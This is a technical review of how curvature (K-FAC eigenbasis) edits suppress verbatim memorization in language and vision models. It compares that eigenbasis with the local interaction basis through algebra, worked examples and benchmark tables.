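One experiment used the EK-FAC eigenvectors to split the solver's answer into bands of different curvature, and showed that good influence estimates depend on the low-curvature bands. Merullo and colleagues associate the same end of the spectrum with memorized text. But each band contains many components, so the experiment doesn't measure what any single component contributes. Recording the individual terms q_ij r_ij / (s_ij + γ) takes little extra work, and a natural next experiment would check whether related training examples influence different queries through the same few components.

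## Separating memorization from shared skills by curvature

Language models can recite some of their training data word for word. Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire found that deleting the eigenbasis components with the lowest curvature mass stops most of this recitation while leaving many reasoning skills almost intact. They propose that memorized text relies on low-curvature components and general skills on high-curvature ones. The edit clearly works on their models, but the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

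### Sharp on one example, flat on average

Earlier research seems to show the opposite. Several studies that Merullo and colleagues review found sharper curvature at memorized examples than at others, and *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the idea to image generators. The usual explanation is that a model that has memorized an example depends on the example's exact details, so a small change can break the fit.

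Averaging over examples resolves the contradiction. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and one direction in weight space that affects the loss on all of them. Each example also has a direction that affects the loss on that example alone.

| Direction | Curvature for an example that uses it | Examples that use it | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Each private direction | 50 | 1 | 0.05 |

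For any single example, the private direction is 50 times as sharp as the shared one, but when curvature is averaged across examples, the shared direction is 20 times as sharp as any private one. Averaging dilutes the private directions. Merullo and colleagues say that these directions largely cancel, but curvatures in a Fisher matrix are never negative, so they can't cancel each other.

Average curvature depends on both how common and how sharp a pattern is. If one passage made up 2% of the data, its private direction would have an average curvature of 1, the same as the shared direction. Low curvature is therefore a sign of rare use, and very common memorized text should survive the edit. The sample outputs fit this prediction. Both edited language models still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, but after "Double, double toil and trouble", from *Macbeth*, they repeated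 the phrase instead of going on to the next line.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the averaging argument on a small image classifier. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to its training data, which it could fit only by memorizing them. For each eigenvector u_k of a layer's exact Fisher matrix, they measured the curvature that each example contributes, c_i = u_kᵀ F_i u_k, where F_i is the Fisher matrix for example i alone. The participation ratio is then

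(Σ_i c_i)² / (n Σ_i c_i²).

It equals 1 if all n examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. In the calculation above, it would be 1 for the shared direction and 0.001 for each private one.

In the classifier's first layer, the participation ratio fell about tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom. Ordinary images dominated the top, and noise images contributed mainly at the bottom. This supports the averaging argument, though the fall was much smaller than in the calculation. But the pattern disappeared when Bernstein and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the ordinary images instead of adding noise images. Mislabeled and correctly labeled images then contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum.

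The same experiments show that memorized examples don't always have private directions. Deleting the top nine eigenvectors of a single noise image's Fisher matrix hardly affected ordinary images, but it lowered accuracy on the noise images as a group from 100% to 75.6%. The noise images must have shared some of their sharp directions. The equivalent deletion for a mislabeled image left 99.8% of the mislabeled group with their memorized labels, so their directions were much closer to private.

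Memorized text may also have low curvature because the model is confident about it. The Fisher matrix uses labels sampled from the model's predictions, so if the model is almost certain of the next token, the gradient is nearly always tiny. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) found that the gap between the two highest output scores of the language model Pythia-2.8B averaged 8.79 on memorized text and 2.01 on other text. If there were only two possible tokens, the curvature with respect to this gap would be about 0.00015 at a gap of 8.79 and 0.10 at a gap of 2.01. Memorized text would then add little to the gradient factor G, even if all of it used the same directions.

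### Memorized text in the activation eigenvectors

Merullo and colleagues mainly studied OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public. They counted a training passage as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens, produced the next 48 exactly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

Before editing anything, they compared how strongly memorized and clean text activated different parts of the eigenbasis. At the input to layer 22, the bottom half of the spectrum responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to clean text. Between them, the response shifted steadily toward clean text from the lower bands to the higher ones. The singular vectors of W also separated the two kinds of text in some layers, but without this consistent order.

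This test used only the activation eigenvectors v_j, which are the PCA basis of the layer's input. The gradient factor affected the order of the eigenvectors but not their directions. The test therefore gives no evidence about the output directions u_i or how W transforms the input. A difference of about a quarter also leaves a lot of overlap, since clean text must activate the bottom half of the spectrum too.

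The separation was larger in a vision transformer with 86 million parameters that classifies images. In its last layer, the top tenth of the spectrum responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to memorized ones. The separation generally grew with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so it depends partly on how the developer trained the network.

### The edit step by step

The MLP in each layer of OLMo-2 has three weight matrices. The gate and up projections map the residual stream to a wider hidden layer, and the down projection maps the result back. Merullo and colleagues edited the gate and up projections in layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32. For each matrix, the method is:

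1. Compute A and G from training text, and use their eigenvectors to find the coefficients C and the curvature mass of each component.
2. Sort the components by curvature mass and keep them, starting from the top, until they account for 60% of the total, (Σ_i λ_i)(Σ_j μ_j).
3. Set the other coefficients to zero and rotate back:

W′ = U_G (C ∘ M) U_Aᵀ.

Here M_ij is 1 if the edit keeps component (i, j) and 0 otherwise, and ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication.

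In the earlier two-by-two example, the first component alone holds 79% of the curvature mass, so the edit would delete the other three.

This edit removes individual components u_i v_jᵀ, whereas EigenDamage removes whole rows and columns of C. The edit doesn't make the matrix smaller, and Merullo and colleagues report that the edited matrices keep their full rank.

Keeping 60% of the curvature mass differs from keeping 60% of the components. A few high-curvature components can hold most of the mass, and the edit then deletes nearly all the others. The mass can also be spread across many private directions. In the calculation with 1,000 examples, the private directions have a total curvature mass of 50, compared with 1 for the shared direction, so keeping 60% of the mass would retain the shared direction and 592 private ones. The edit can remove most memorization only if the shared directions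 hold much of the total mass.

### Recitation after the edit

Merullo and colleagues compared the edit with two alternatives. The first, BalancedSubnet, is a supervised method that learns which individual weights to switch off, using examples of text to forget and text to retain. The second deletes the smallest singular values of W and requires no data. The table shows the share of memorized texts that each model still recited exactly. The quotations are famous lines that were not used to fit or tune any of the methods.

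| Model | Method | Training passages | Unseen quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B | K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B | K-FAC edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

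The K-FAC edit suppressed far more of the unseen quotations than BalancedSubnet did and kept the text more coherent. BalancedSubnet often responded to a memorized prompt by repeating the word "measure", while the K-FAC edit usually produced a fluent alternative.

The edit still damaged the model's ordinary predictions. Perplexity on general text rose by 20% in the 7B model. Merullo and colleagues also measured how well each edited model preserved the original ranking of the ten most likely next tokens, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The K-FAC edit scored 0.91 and BalancedSubnet 0.97.

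The two columns of recitation rates aren't directly comparable, because a quotation requires only 8 correct tokens in a row while a training passage requires 48. If an edit left each token with an independent 94% chance of being right, it would preserve 5% of the passages and 61% of the quotations, close to BalancedSubnet's 6% and 60%. Real errors aren't independent, but this example shows that the gap between BalancedSubnet's two scores isn't enough to prove that it fails on unseen text. The difference in length doesn't affect comparisons between methods on the same quotations.

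Exact recitation under greedy decoding is also a narrow test. When up to a quarter of the tokens were allowed to differ, the edited 7B model still recited 8.8% of the passages and 23.8% of the quotations. Changing the position of the prompt in the text doubled the average exact match, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) generated 21 outputs per prompt, using greedy decoding, random sampling and beam search, which explores several continuations at once. They still recovered 24% of memorized continuations after their own edits and 32% after those of an earlier method. Merullo and colleagues didn't test sampling or beam search. They don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect some to return after further training.

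The vision experiment is a cleaner test because every memorized image also has a correct label. Merullo and colleagues trained the image classifier with random labels on 10% of its images. They then edited the up and down projections in the first and last of its 12 layers, keeping 75% of the curvature mass.

| Method | Memorized images given their random label | Memorized images given their true label | Accuracy on new images |
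|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The edited classifier must still have had a general way to recognize most of the mislabeled images, but memorization had overridden it. Its accuracy on new images also improved, though it stayed below the 77.2% of a classifier trained without random labels.

### Tasks between recitation and reasoning

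Recalling facts and doing arithmetic are neither purely memorization nor purely reasoning. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited 7B model on a range of benchmarks and found that performance declined gradually from one kind of task to the next. Open-book questions come with a source that contains the answer, while closed-book questions require the model to recall it.

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept | Example |
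|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with sources: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | PopQA: 80.7% to 59.8% |
| Math | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% to 3.4% |

These ranges cover only selected benchmarks, and the full results are less consistent. Accuracy on multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, which is 40% of the original score. The model kept 63% of its original score on counting objects and 88% on following directions, both of which require keeping track of quantities. The gain on Boolean expressions amounts to only about 12 more correct answers out of 250, so it may be due to chance.

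The errors suggest that calculation suffers more than reasoning. One problem gives Seattle 20 sheep, Charleston four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and set up the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Similarly, accuracy on a set of hard computer science questions stayed at about 26%, while accuracy on the math questions from the same benchmark fell from 23.4% to 15.8%.

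Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It barely changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the relation between companies and their chief executives. This fits the averaging argument, since a direction that few examples use has low average curvature. However, Merullo and colleagues ranked the relations by frequency only roughly, using results from an earlier model with different training data.

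Activations gave a similar ordering of tasks. In the edited layers, memorized text activated the bottom half of the spectrum about 1.6 times as strongly as open-book science questions did. Simple addition and subtraction also activated the bottom of the spectrum relatively strongly, more like memorized text. The activation pattern therefore gives some indication of which tasks an edit will harm.

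The arithmetic result may arise because the model memorized many sums, much as people learn multiplication tables, or because it calculates them with a precise mechanism that few other tasks use. Both would have low average curvature, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between the two from their results.

Arithmetic might also be fragile under any edit, because a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. But BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit did, and the model still solved 61.0% of the GSM8K problems. General damage to the model is therefore unlikely to explain all of the loss in arithmetic. BalancedSubnet suppressed selected memorized passages while preserving most arithmetic, although it left most of the unseen quotations intact.

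### Whether curvature explains the effect

The SVD results challenge the curvature explanation. On the 7B model, deleting small singular values worked about as well as the K-FAC edit, without using activations or gradients. The difference on unseen quotations, 16.1% against 17.5%, is about seven quotations out of 512. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the large singular values of W may happen to correspond to directions of high curvature, but they didn't measure this. Curvature had a clearer advantage on the 1B model's quotations and in the image classifier.

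On the 7B model, the best SVD edit was in layer 21, while the K-FAC edit was in layers 23 to 25. Merullo and colleagues chose the best settings for each method separately, which is fair for comparing practical tools. But to isolate the effect of the coordinates, they would have needed to edit the same matrices with both methods and remove the same amount from each.

Methods that don't use curvature can also suppress recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro searched for attention heads that could be removed without making a model worse on general text. They removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL. The number of 32-token continuations that the model recited fell from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity improved from 10.08 to 9.16 on the kind of text they had used to choose the heads. Removing the same number of heads at random reduced recitation further, to 330, but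 raised perplexity to 146.82.

Recitation is therefore easy to break, so a low recitation rate is weak evidence that an edit has found where memories are stored. A harder test is whether the edit spares other abilities. The K-FAC edit preserves logical reasoning well, but comparing it with SVD or head pruning on the same tasks would show how much of that success is due to curvature.

The choice of layers also limits what the result shows. Merullo and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and used known memorized passages to pick the best, although ranking components within a layer requires no such passages. Goodfire's companion article, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, suggests that future versions might choose the layers from dataset statistics alone.

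In experiments by Bernstein and colleagues, how well memorization could be separated depended strongly on the layer. In the first layer of the classifier trained on noise images, keeping about 45 eigenvectors restored nearly full accuracy on ordinary images, while the classifier gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their memorized labels. In the last layer, accuracy on ordinary and noise images rose together as more eigenvectors were kept, so no threshold could separate them. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that changing a small set of parameters, mostly in the lower layers, removes memorization from Pythia models. The layers edited in OLMo-2 were relatively late, but the methods and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

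The data used to measure curvature can matter as much as the choice of layer. In the classifier with mislabeled images, Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix once from correctly labeled images and once from a sample of all the training images. In a late layer, the correctly labeled images gave a much better separation. When the researchers edited all the layers together, the separation largely disappeared unless they used the correctly labeled images. Selecting those images requires knowing which labels are wrong, so this version loses the advantage of not needing that information.

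Bernstein and colleagues used each layer's exact Fisher matrix, so the separation between memorized and ordinary images can't be just a side effect of K-FAC's approximation. But the exact eigenvectors are generally not rank-one matrices, so the result is stronger evidence for using curvature to separate memorization than for the particular components u_i v_jᵀ.

Merullo and colleagues ranked those components by K-FAC's uncorrected eigenvalues, without the coefficients C_ij that the pruning score includes. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a reproduction project on Hugging Face, is meant to compare their ranking with one based on λ_i μ_j C_ij². It lists the original paper's figures as targets but gives no measurements of its own.

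Including the coefficients might make the edit worse at suppressing memorization. Suppose a shared component has a curvature mass of 1 and a coefficient of 1, while a component used to recite one passage has a curvature mass of 0.05 and a coefficient of 5. Ranking by curvature alone puts the shared component first. Multiplying by the squared coefficient gives scores of 1 and 1.25, which reverses the order. The second ranking better limits the average increase in loss, but it would protect any memory that the network stores with large coefficients.

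### Useful mechanisms in flat directions

A weak but useful pattern can also have low curvature. Bernstein and colleagues show this with a linear model whose inputs contain r informative features and d "barcode" features, which are random noise with variance 1. Some of the n training labels are wrong. The barcode features correlate slightly with the errors by chance, so a least-squares fit uses them to memorize the wrong labels.

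Deleting the barcode coefficients after training reduces the expected squared error on new, correctly labeled data by

σ² d / (n − r − d − 1),

where σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With 10 informative features, 500 barcode features and 1,011 examples, the reduction is σ² itself. With 10,011 examples it is only about 0.05σ², because the barcode features then correlate much less with the errors.

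A real edit doesn't know which features are barcodes and has to rely on the eigenvectors of the data. An informative feature is distinguishable from the noise only if its variance exceeds

1 + √(d / (n − r)).

This threshold is about 1.71 for the smaller dataset. An informative feature with a variance of 1.5 is stronger than any single barcode feature, but the eigenvectors mix it with the barcode features, so deleting the low-variance eigenvectors also deletes part of the useful feature. With the larger dataset, the threshold falls to 1.22 and the feature stands out. Deleting nothing gives the lowest error when few labels are wrong, but when many are wrong, deleting some of the eigenvectors works best, even though it loses some useful information.

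Bernstein and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a small transformer. Each input was a series of number pairs generated by a hidden linear rule, and the model had to infer the rule to predict the last number. Early in training it could infer new rules, but later it memorized the limited set of rules in its training data and did worse on new ones. Keeping only the top eigenvectors in the second block's MLP recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules but reduced performance on the memorized ones. The same edit in any other layer made the model worse on both.

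*CrispEdit* (2026) presents a method for changing what a language model knows. It uses K-FAC to confine the changes to low-curvature directions so that the model's other abilities suffer less. Such an edit would put deliberate corrections in the same part of the spectrum that Merullo and colleagues delete. Low curvature shows that a change has little effect on average, which is equally true whether the change affects a recited web page, a rare fact or a precise method for adding numbers.

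Goodfire's companion article describes the memorization edit as potentially heavy-handed and suggests retraining some of the lost abilities afterward. Merullo and colleagues also caution that the directions used for arithmetic could implement a sophisticated mechanism rather than store memorized answers. Deleting all of a matrix's low-curvature components at once can't show which is true, because it removes both memories and rarely used mechanisms.

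## How the eigenbasis differs from the local interaction basis

Merullo and colleagues study what low-curvature directions might store. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues regard these directions as clutter that a good description should leave out, and the local interaction basis (LIB) is based on that idea. LIB is computed from almost the same two averages as K-FAC but combines them differently, so its axes are generally different.

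### Weights that are free to vary

Suppose a layer has three inputs, a_1, a_2 and a_3, and a_3 always equals a_1 + a_2. For any one output, adding t to the weights on a_1 and a_2 and subtracting t from the weight on a_3 changes the output by t(a_1 + a_2 − a_3), which is zero. We can make this change independently for each of the p outputs, so one linear dependence among the activations gives p independent directions in weight space that leave the layer's outputs unchanged.

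Linear dependence among the gradients has a similar effect. If later layers use only the sum s_1 + s_2, a change to W that adds to s_1 what it subtracts from s_2 does not affect the network's output. Such a change can be made through the weights on any of the q inputs, which gives q free directions.

Together, these dependencies can leave most of a layer's weight directions with no curvature. The weight gradient is always g aᵀ, so if the activations span r_A dimensions and the gradients span r_G, at most r_A r_G of the pq weight directions have any curvature. If each spans half of its space, at least three quarters of the directions have none.

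If activations are dependent, the weights can change by any amount in certain directions without affecting the layer's output, but a dependence among gradients guarantees only that small changes leave the network's output the same. For example, suppose the network's output depends on s_2 only through s_2², and s_2 is zero on every input. The gradient with respect to s_2 is then always zero, but moving s_2 away from zero still changes the output.

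Activations in a real network are rarely exactly dependent, so Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues also count near-dependence. If the activations along some direction have a typical size of 0.01, changing a weight on that direction by 1 changes the output by only about 0.01. They leave open how small an effect must be to count as noise.

A dependence in the training data might also not hold on new inputs. They argue that weight decay reduces this risk because it pushes weights toward zero if they don't affect the training loss. A network trained this way should be largely unaffected by activity in directions that were absent during training.

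Their paper identifies one more source of freedom, which LIB doesn't remove. If two ReLU neurons switch on and off on the same inputs, the pair acts like part of a linear layer, so their incoming and outgoing weights can be mixed in many ways without changing the result.

Removing free directions should also make a network easier to interpret, because it leaves fewer interactions to explain. For ReLU networks, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues construct a description in which each free direction caused by dependent activations or synchronized neurons removes at least one interaction between adjacent layers. This construction is awkward to extend to near-dependence, so they propose a more practical method, the interaction basis.

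### From K-FAC's Hessian to a different basis

The interaction basis starts from the Hessian of the squared-error behavioral loss. Let J_km be the derivative of the network's output f_k with respect to s_m. The derivative of f_k with respect to the weight W_mn is then J_km a_n. Up to a constant factor, the Hessian's entry for the weights W_mn and W_m′n′ is

E[a_n a_n′ Σ_k J_km J_km′].

The corresponding entry of the Fisher matrix is E[a_n a_n′ g_m g_m′]. For squared error, the two entries agree, because averaging g_m g_m′ over labels sampled from the model gives Σ_k J_km J_km′, again up to a constant. For a language model, the Fisher matrix also weights the outputs by the predicted probabilities.

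Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues then adopt K-FAC's two approximations, citing Martens and Grosse. They average activations and gradients separately and ignore curvature between layers. This gives G ⊗ A, whose eigenvectors would form the Kronecker-factored eigenbasis.

But they want a single set of axes for the activations, so they carry the gradients one step further back, through W. If a feeds only into this layer, the gradient with respect to a is Wᵀg, and its second moment is

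Γ = E[Wᵀg gᵀW] = WᵀGW.

Γ and A are both q by q matrices that describe the same space. A direction in that space is irrelevant if it has no variance under A or no sensitivity under Γ. Every direction that W maps to zero has no sensitivity. To rank the remaining directions, the method looks for coordinates in which A and Γ are both diagonal. Two symmetric matrices rarely share a full set of eigenvectors, so the method generally has to stretch the space as well as rotate it.

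### LIB step by step

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turn this idea into an algorithm that works backward from the output:

1. Choose a series of layers, such as the points after every attention and MLP layer in a transformer. In the last one, subtract the mean from the activations and rotate them into their PCA basis.
2. Go back one layer. Subtract the mean, rotate into the PCA basis, drop directions with almost no variance and divide each of the others by its standard deviation. The activations are now "whitened", meaning that they have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.
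3. For every data point, compute the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of each LIB feature in the next layer with respect to each whitened activation. Stack these Jacobians into one tall matrix and find its right singular vectors.
4. Rotate the whitened activations to align with those vectors. Drop directions whose singular values are almost zero and multiply each of the others by its singular value, scaled for the number of data points.
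5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier layer.

Whitening comes before the second rotation because whitened data have the same covariance after any rotation. Aligning the axes with the Jacobian therefore doesn't reintroduce correlations. The final multiplication gives large values to features that strongly affect the next layer. When the algorithm moves back another layer, these features count for more in the next Jacobian, which passes information about importance backward through the network. (The main formula in the earlier theory paper divides by the singular values at this step, but its appendix and the LIB paper multiply.)

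Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues prove that if every layer is linear, each LIB feature connects to exactly one feature in the next layer, and the network becomes a set of parallel chains. K-FAC's curvature is exact for linear networks with squared error, but the coefficients C_ij can still be dense, so exact curvature doesn't guarantee sparse connections. With nonlinear layers, the singular vectors of the Jacobian at one data point give the sparsest interactions at that point. Using the stacked Jacobians for a whole dataset is a reasonable guess, but unproven.

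In a transformer, a feature at one position can affect features at many later positions, so computing every derivative is slow. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues multiply the next layer's features at each position by a random +1 or −1, add the results over positions and differentiate the sum. The unwanted cross terms cancel on average. For GPT2-small, which has 85 million parameters, this step still took about 24 hours on A100 GPUs for 512,000 tokens. The PCA step used 51 million tokens.

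The original version of the method, now called the global interaction basis, uses derivatives of the final layer instead of the next layer in step 3. This makes it closer to K-FAC, whose gradients also measure effects at the end of the network. In a small transformer that adds numbers, the global version needed 131 interactions across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP to keep 99.9% accuracy, compared with 133 and 82 for LIB. Most of the tests used LIB because it takes less computation.

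A similar method has since appeared in physics. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) averages JᵀJ over 8,000 events, where J is the Jacobian of the model's output head with respect to a vector of 256 standardized activations. The eigenvectors of this average are directions ranked by their effect on the output. The method keeps a direction only if it reappears on a separate set of events.

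### The algebra relating LIB to K-FAC

The relation between the two methods follows from their definitions. Take one activation space with covariance A and Jacobian second moment Γ = E[JᵀJ], and assume that the irrelevant directions are already gone, so both matrices are invertible. Write A = U_A D U_Aᵀ, where D is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues μ_j. Whitening turns Γ into

D^½ U_Aᵀ Γ U_A D^½ = R Λ Rᵀ,

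where R is a rotation and Λ is diagonal. The LIB features are â = T a, with

T = Λ^½ Rᵀ D^−½ U_Aᵀ.

In the new coordinates the covariance is

T A Tᵀ = Λ^½ Rᵀ R Λ^½ = Λ,

and the Jacobian second moment is

(T⁻¹)ᵀ Γ T⁻¹ = Λ^−½ Rᵀ (R Λ Rᵀ) R Λ^−½ = I.

LIB therefore makes A diagonal and turns Γ into the identity. Multiplying the two transformed matrices gives T (AΓ) T⁻¹ = Λ, so the diagonal entries of Λ are the eigenvalues of AΓ. The variance of each LIB feature is one of these eigenvalues.

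K-FAC diagonalizes A with a rotation of the layer's input space and G with a rotation of its output space. Neither rotation uses W directly. LIB uses a single transformation of one space, which need not be a rotation and which depends on W through the Jacobian.

If Γ comes from K-FAC's own loss gradients, so that Γ = WᵀGW, the link is even closer. Λ then holds the squared singular values of G^½ W A^½, the matrix that Thoma and colleagues use to compress language models. The sum of the eigenvalues is

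Σ_k Λ_k = Σ_ij λ_i μ_j C_ij²,

which is twice the total of the EigenDamage pruning scores. The two bases divide the same total in different ways, with pq components in the eigenbasis and at most min(p, q) features with nonzero eigenvalues in the interaction basis.

In the earlier example with two inputs and two outputs, K-FAC's input directions were the sum and the difference of the inputs. With the same A, G and W, Γ is diag(4, 0.04), and AΓ has eigenvalues of about 10.04 and 0.064. The first feature of the interaction basis is almost exactly a_1, which determines the output that matters most to the loss. The second is roughly proportional to a_2 − 0.6a_1, the part of a_2 that can't be predicted from a_1. Dropping the second feature gives a predicted increase in loss of half its eigenvalue, the same as for the best rank-one approximation of the layer.

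Engineers use the same algebra to simplify models of physical systems. Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, study systems such as fluid flows, where disturbances with little variance can strongly affect what happens later but PCA tends to discard them. Their method scales the axes so that the covariance of the system's state and the second moment of the gradients become the same diagonal matrix, Λ^½. Apart from this scaling, the axes are those of the interaction basis.

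Otto and colleagues also show how the eigenvalues bound prediction error. If the state has a Gaussian distribution, the best prediction of the output from the r leading coordinates has a mean squared error of at most the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, Λ_{r+1} + … + Λ_n. The bound holds for nonlinear functions, so it would apply to the global interaction basis if activations were Gaussian. Activations after a ReLU aren't Gaussian, since none of them are negative, but Otto and colleagues expect similar bounds for many other distributions.

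LIB averages over a dataset, but the same calculation works for a single input. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) replaces A with a matrix that measures how strongly each hidden neuron responds to small changes in the network's input. In two very small networks, the leading direction moved to different neurons when activations saturated (stopped responding to changes), a shift that an averaged basis can't show.

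### Changing the scale of an activation

K-FAC's eigenvectors depend on the scale of each neuron, which training can set arbitrarily in a ReLU network. Suppose A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and Γ = I. Multiplying the first activation by 3 and dividing the weights applied to it by 3 leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the eigenvectors of A. The local interaction basis (LIB) removes this dependence on scale.

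| | Original | First activation multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | [[18, 3], [3, 2]] |
| Γ | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1/9, 0], [0, 1]] |
| Angle of A's leading eigenvector from the first axis | 45° | about 10° |
| Eigenvalues of A | 3 and 1 | about 18.5 and 1.5 |
| Eigenvalues of AΓ | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |

K-FAC's leading input direction weights the two activations equally before the change but puts almost all its weight on the first afterward. The ratio between the two curvatures also rises from 3 to nearly 13 for every output direction, so a memorization edit with a fixed threshold might delete different components from two networks that compute the same function.

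The LIB features take the same values on every input before and after the rescaling. In the original coordinates, they are (a_1 + a_2)/√2 and (a_1 − a_2)/√2. In the rescaled network, LIB divides the first activation by 3 before adding or subtracting, which undoes the rescaling. The two features' activation patterns are then (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are only about 37 degrees apart. LIB features are uncorrelated over the data, but their directions don't have to be perpendicular.

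The same result holds for any invertible linear change of coordinates S. A becomes SASᵀ and Γ becomes (S⁻¹)ᵀΓS⁻¹, so AΓ becomes S(AΓ)S⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. If no two eigenvalues are equal, the features also stay the same, except that their signs may flip.

As a training method, K-FAC does have this invariance. Martens and Grosse show that, without damping, its training step equals an ordinary gradient step in a network whose activations and gradients are both centered and whitened. In that network A and G are identity matrices, so every direction is an eigenvector of both and K-FAC has no preferred axes. The local interaction basis still has preferred axes after whitening removes the arbitrary scales, because it uses the connections between layers to choose them.

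Invariance to scale doesn't solve every problem with the eigenbasis. In the earlier example of two equally common mechanisms, if W is the identity, A and Γ are both ½I, so AΓ is ¼I and LIB can't find the mechanisms either. It loses the pairing for the same reason K-FAC does. The mismatch between K-FAC's eigenvectors and the exact ones, which Hong and colleagues found grows with depth, is therefore also a reason to be cautious about the theory behind LIB.

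### Other differences

The two methods also differ in what they measure and what they describe.

| | K-FAC eigenbasis | LIB |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A layer's weights | The activations at one point in the network |
| Axes | pq rank-one matrices | At most one direction per activation dimension |
| Mean activation | Included | Subtracted |
| Sensitivity | Gradients of the loss at the layer's output | Derivatives of the next layer's features |

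Centering matters when activations have a large mean. If one neuron has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, its mean square is 101, and K-FAC may rank its direction first even though the neuron hardly varies. That ranking is correct for curvature, since changing a weight on a nearly constant input shifts the output on every example, as changing a bias would. But it doesn't help someone looking for features that distinguish one input from another. LIB keeps the constant part as a separate coordinate.

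K-FAC and LIB weight inputs differently because they measure sensitivity differently. K-FAC uses loss gradients, so it gives little weight to text that the model predicts confidently. LIB uses derivatives of the features, which can be large however confident the model is. Confidently memorized text might therefore influence LIB more than K-FAC, though no one seems to have tested this. LIB can also keep a feature whose effects on the next layer cancel out later in the network, even though the loss gradient would indicate that the feature is irrelevant.

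Because LIB describes activations, it needs a separate measure of how features interact. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues use integrated gradients, which multiply a feature's value by its average effect on a feature in the next layer as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. The interaction strength is the root mean square of this product over the dataset. In a linear layer, the squared interaction strength equals the squared weight between the two features times the mean square of the input feature. The counterpart in the eigenbasis is C_ij² μ_j, the signal that a component sends to the layer's output.

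### Small networks: LIB against PCA

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues compared the local interaction basis (LIB) with principal component analysis (PCA), which uses only the variance of the activations. They first trained five one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. Transformers usually solve this task using sines and cosines at a few frequencies, such as cos(ω(x + y)), so an interpretable feature should follow a single frequency.

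LIB was better than PCA at leaving out irrelevant features. Between the attention and MLP layers, the researchers looked for features that received input from the previous layer but had no visible effect on the next. Across the five models, they found 14 among the leading PCA features and 3 among the leading LIB features. PCA also kept many irrelevant features just before the final linear layer, but this is easy to fix by applying PCA after that layer instead.

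The LIB features weren't clearly easier to interpret than the PCA features. Among the ten most important features in each layer, across five models, 74 LIB features and 68 PCA features had more than 90% of their variance at a single frequency. LIB's lead came from one model, where it had 13 such features and PCA had 5. In the other four models combined, PCA had 63 and LIB had 61.

Results for interactions were also mixed. To remove an interaction, the researchers set the earlier feature to zero when computing one later feature but left it intact for the others. They removed the weakest interactions first and counted how many the model needed for 99.9% accuracy. LIB needed fewer interactions across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP layer in only three. An algorithm that groups strongly interacting features only sometimes separated the frequencies.

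LIB did better on CIFAR-10, where it needed fewer interactions than PCA in every layer of all five networks. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified about 47% of images correctly. In the network studied most closely, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

In each layer, LIB also found a single direction that distinguishes animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this information over several directions. If we pick a random animal and a random vehicle, the network's full output ranks them correctly 94.6% of the time, and the LIB direction in the last layer does so 93.2% of the time.

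Whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle explains only 54% of the variance along this direction. The rest could be noise or a second function. To find out, the researchers replaced each image's value along the direction with the average for its true category, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles. It is weaker evidence against a second function, because the edit also gave the network correct information about each image's category, which could have hidden a loss of accuracy from removing that function.

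### GPT2-small and the limits of a basis

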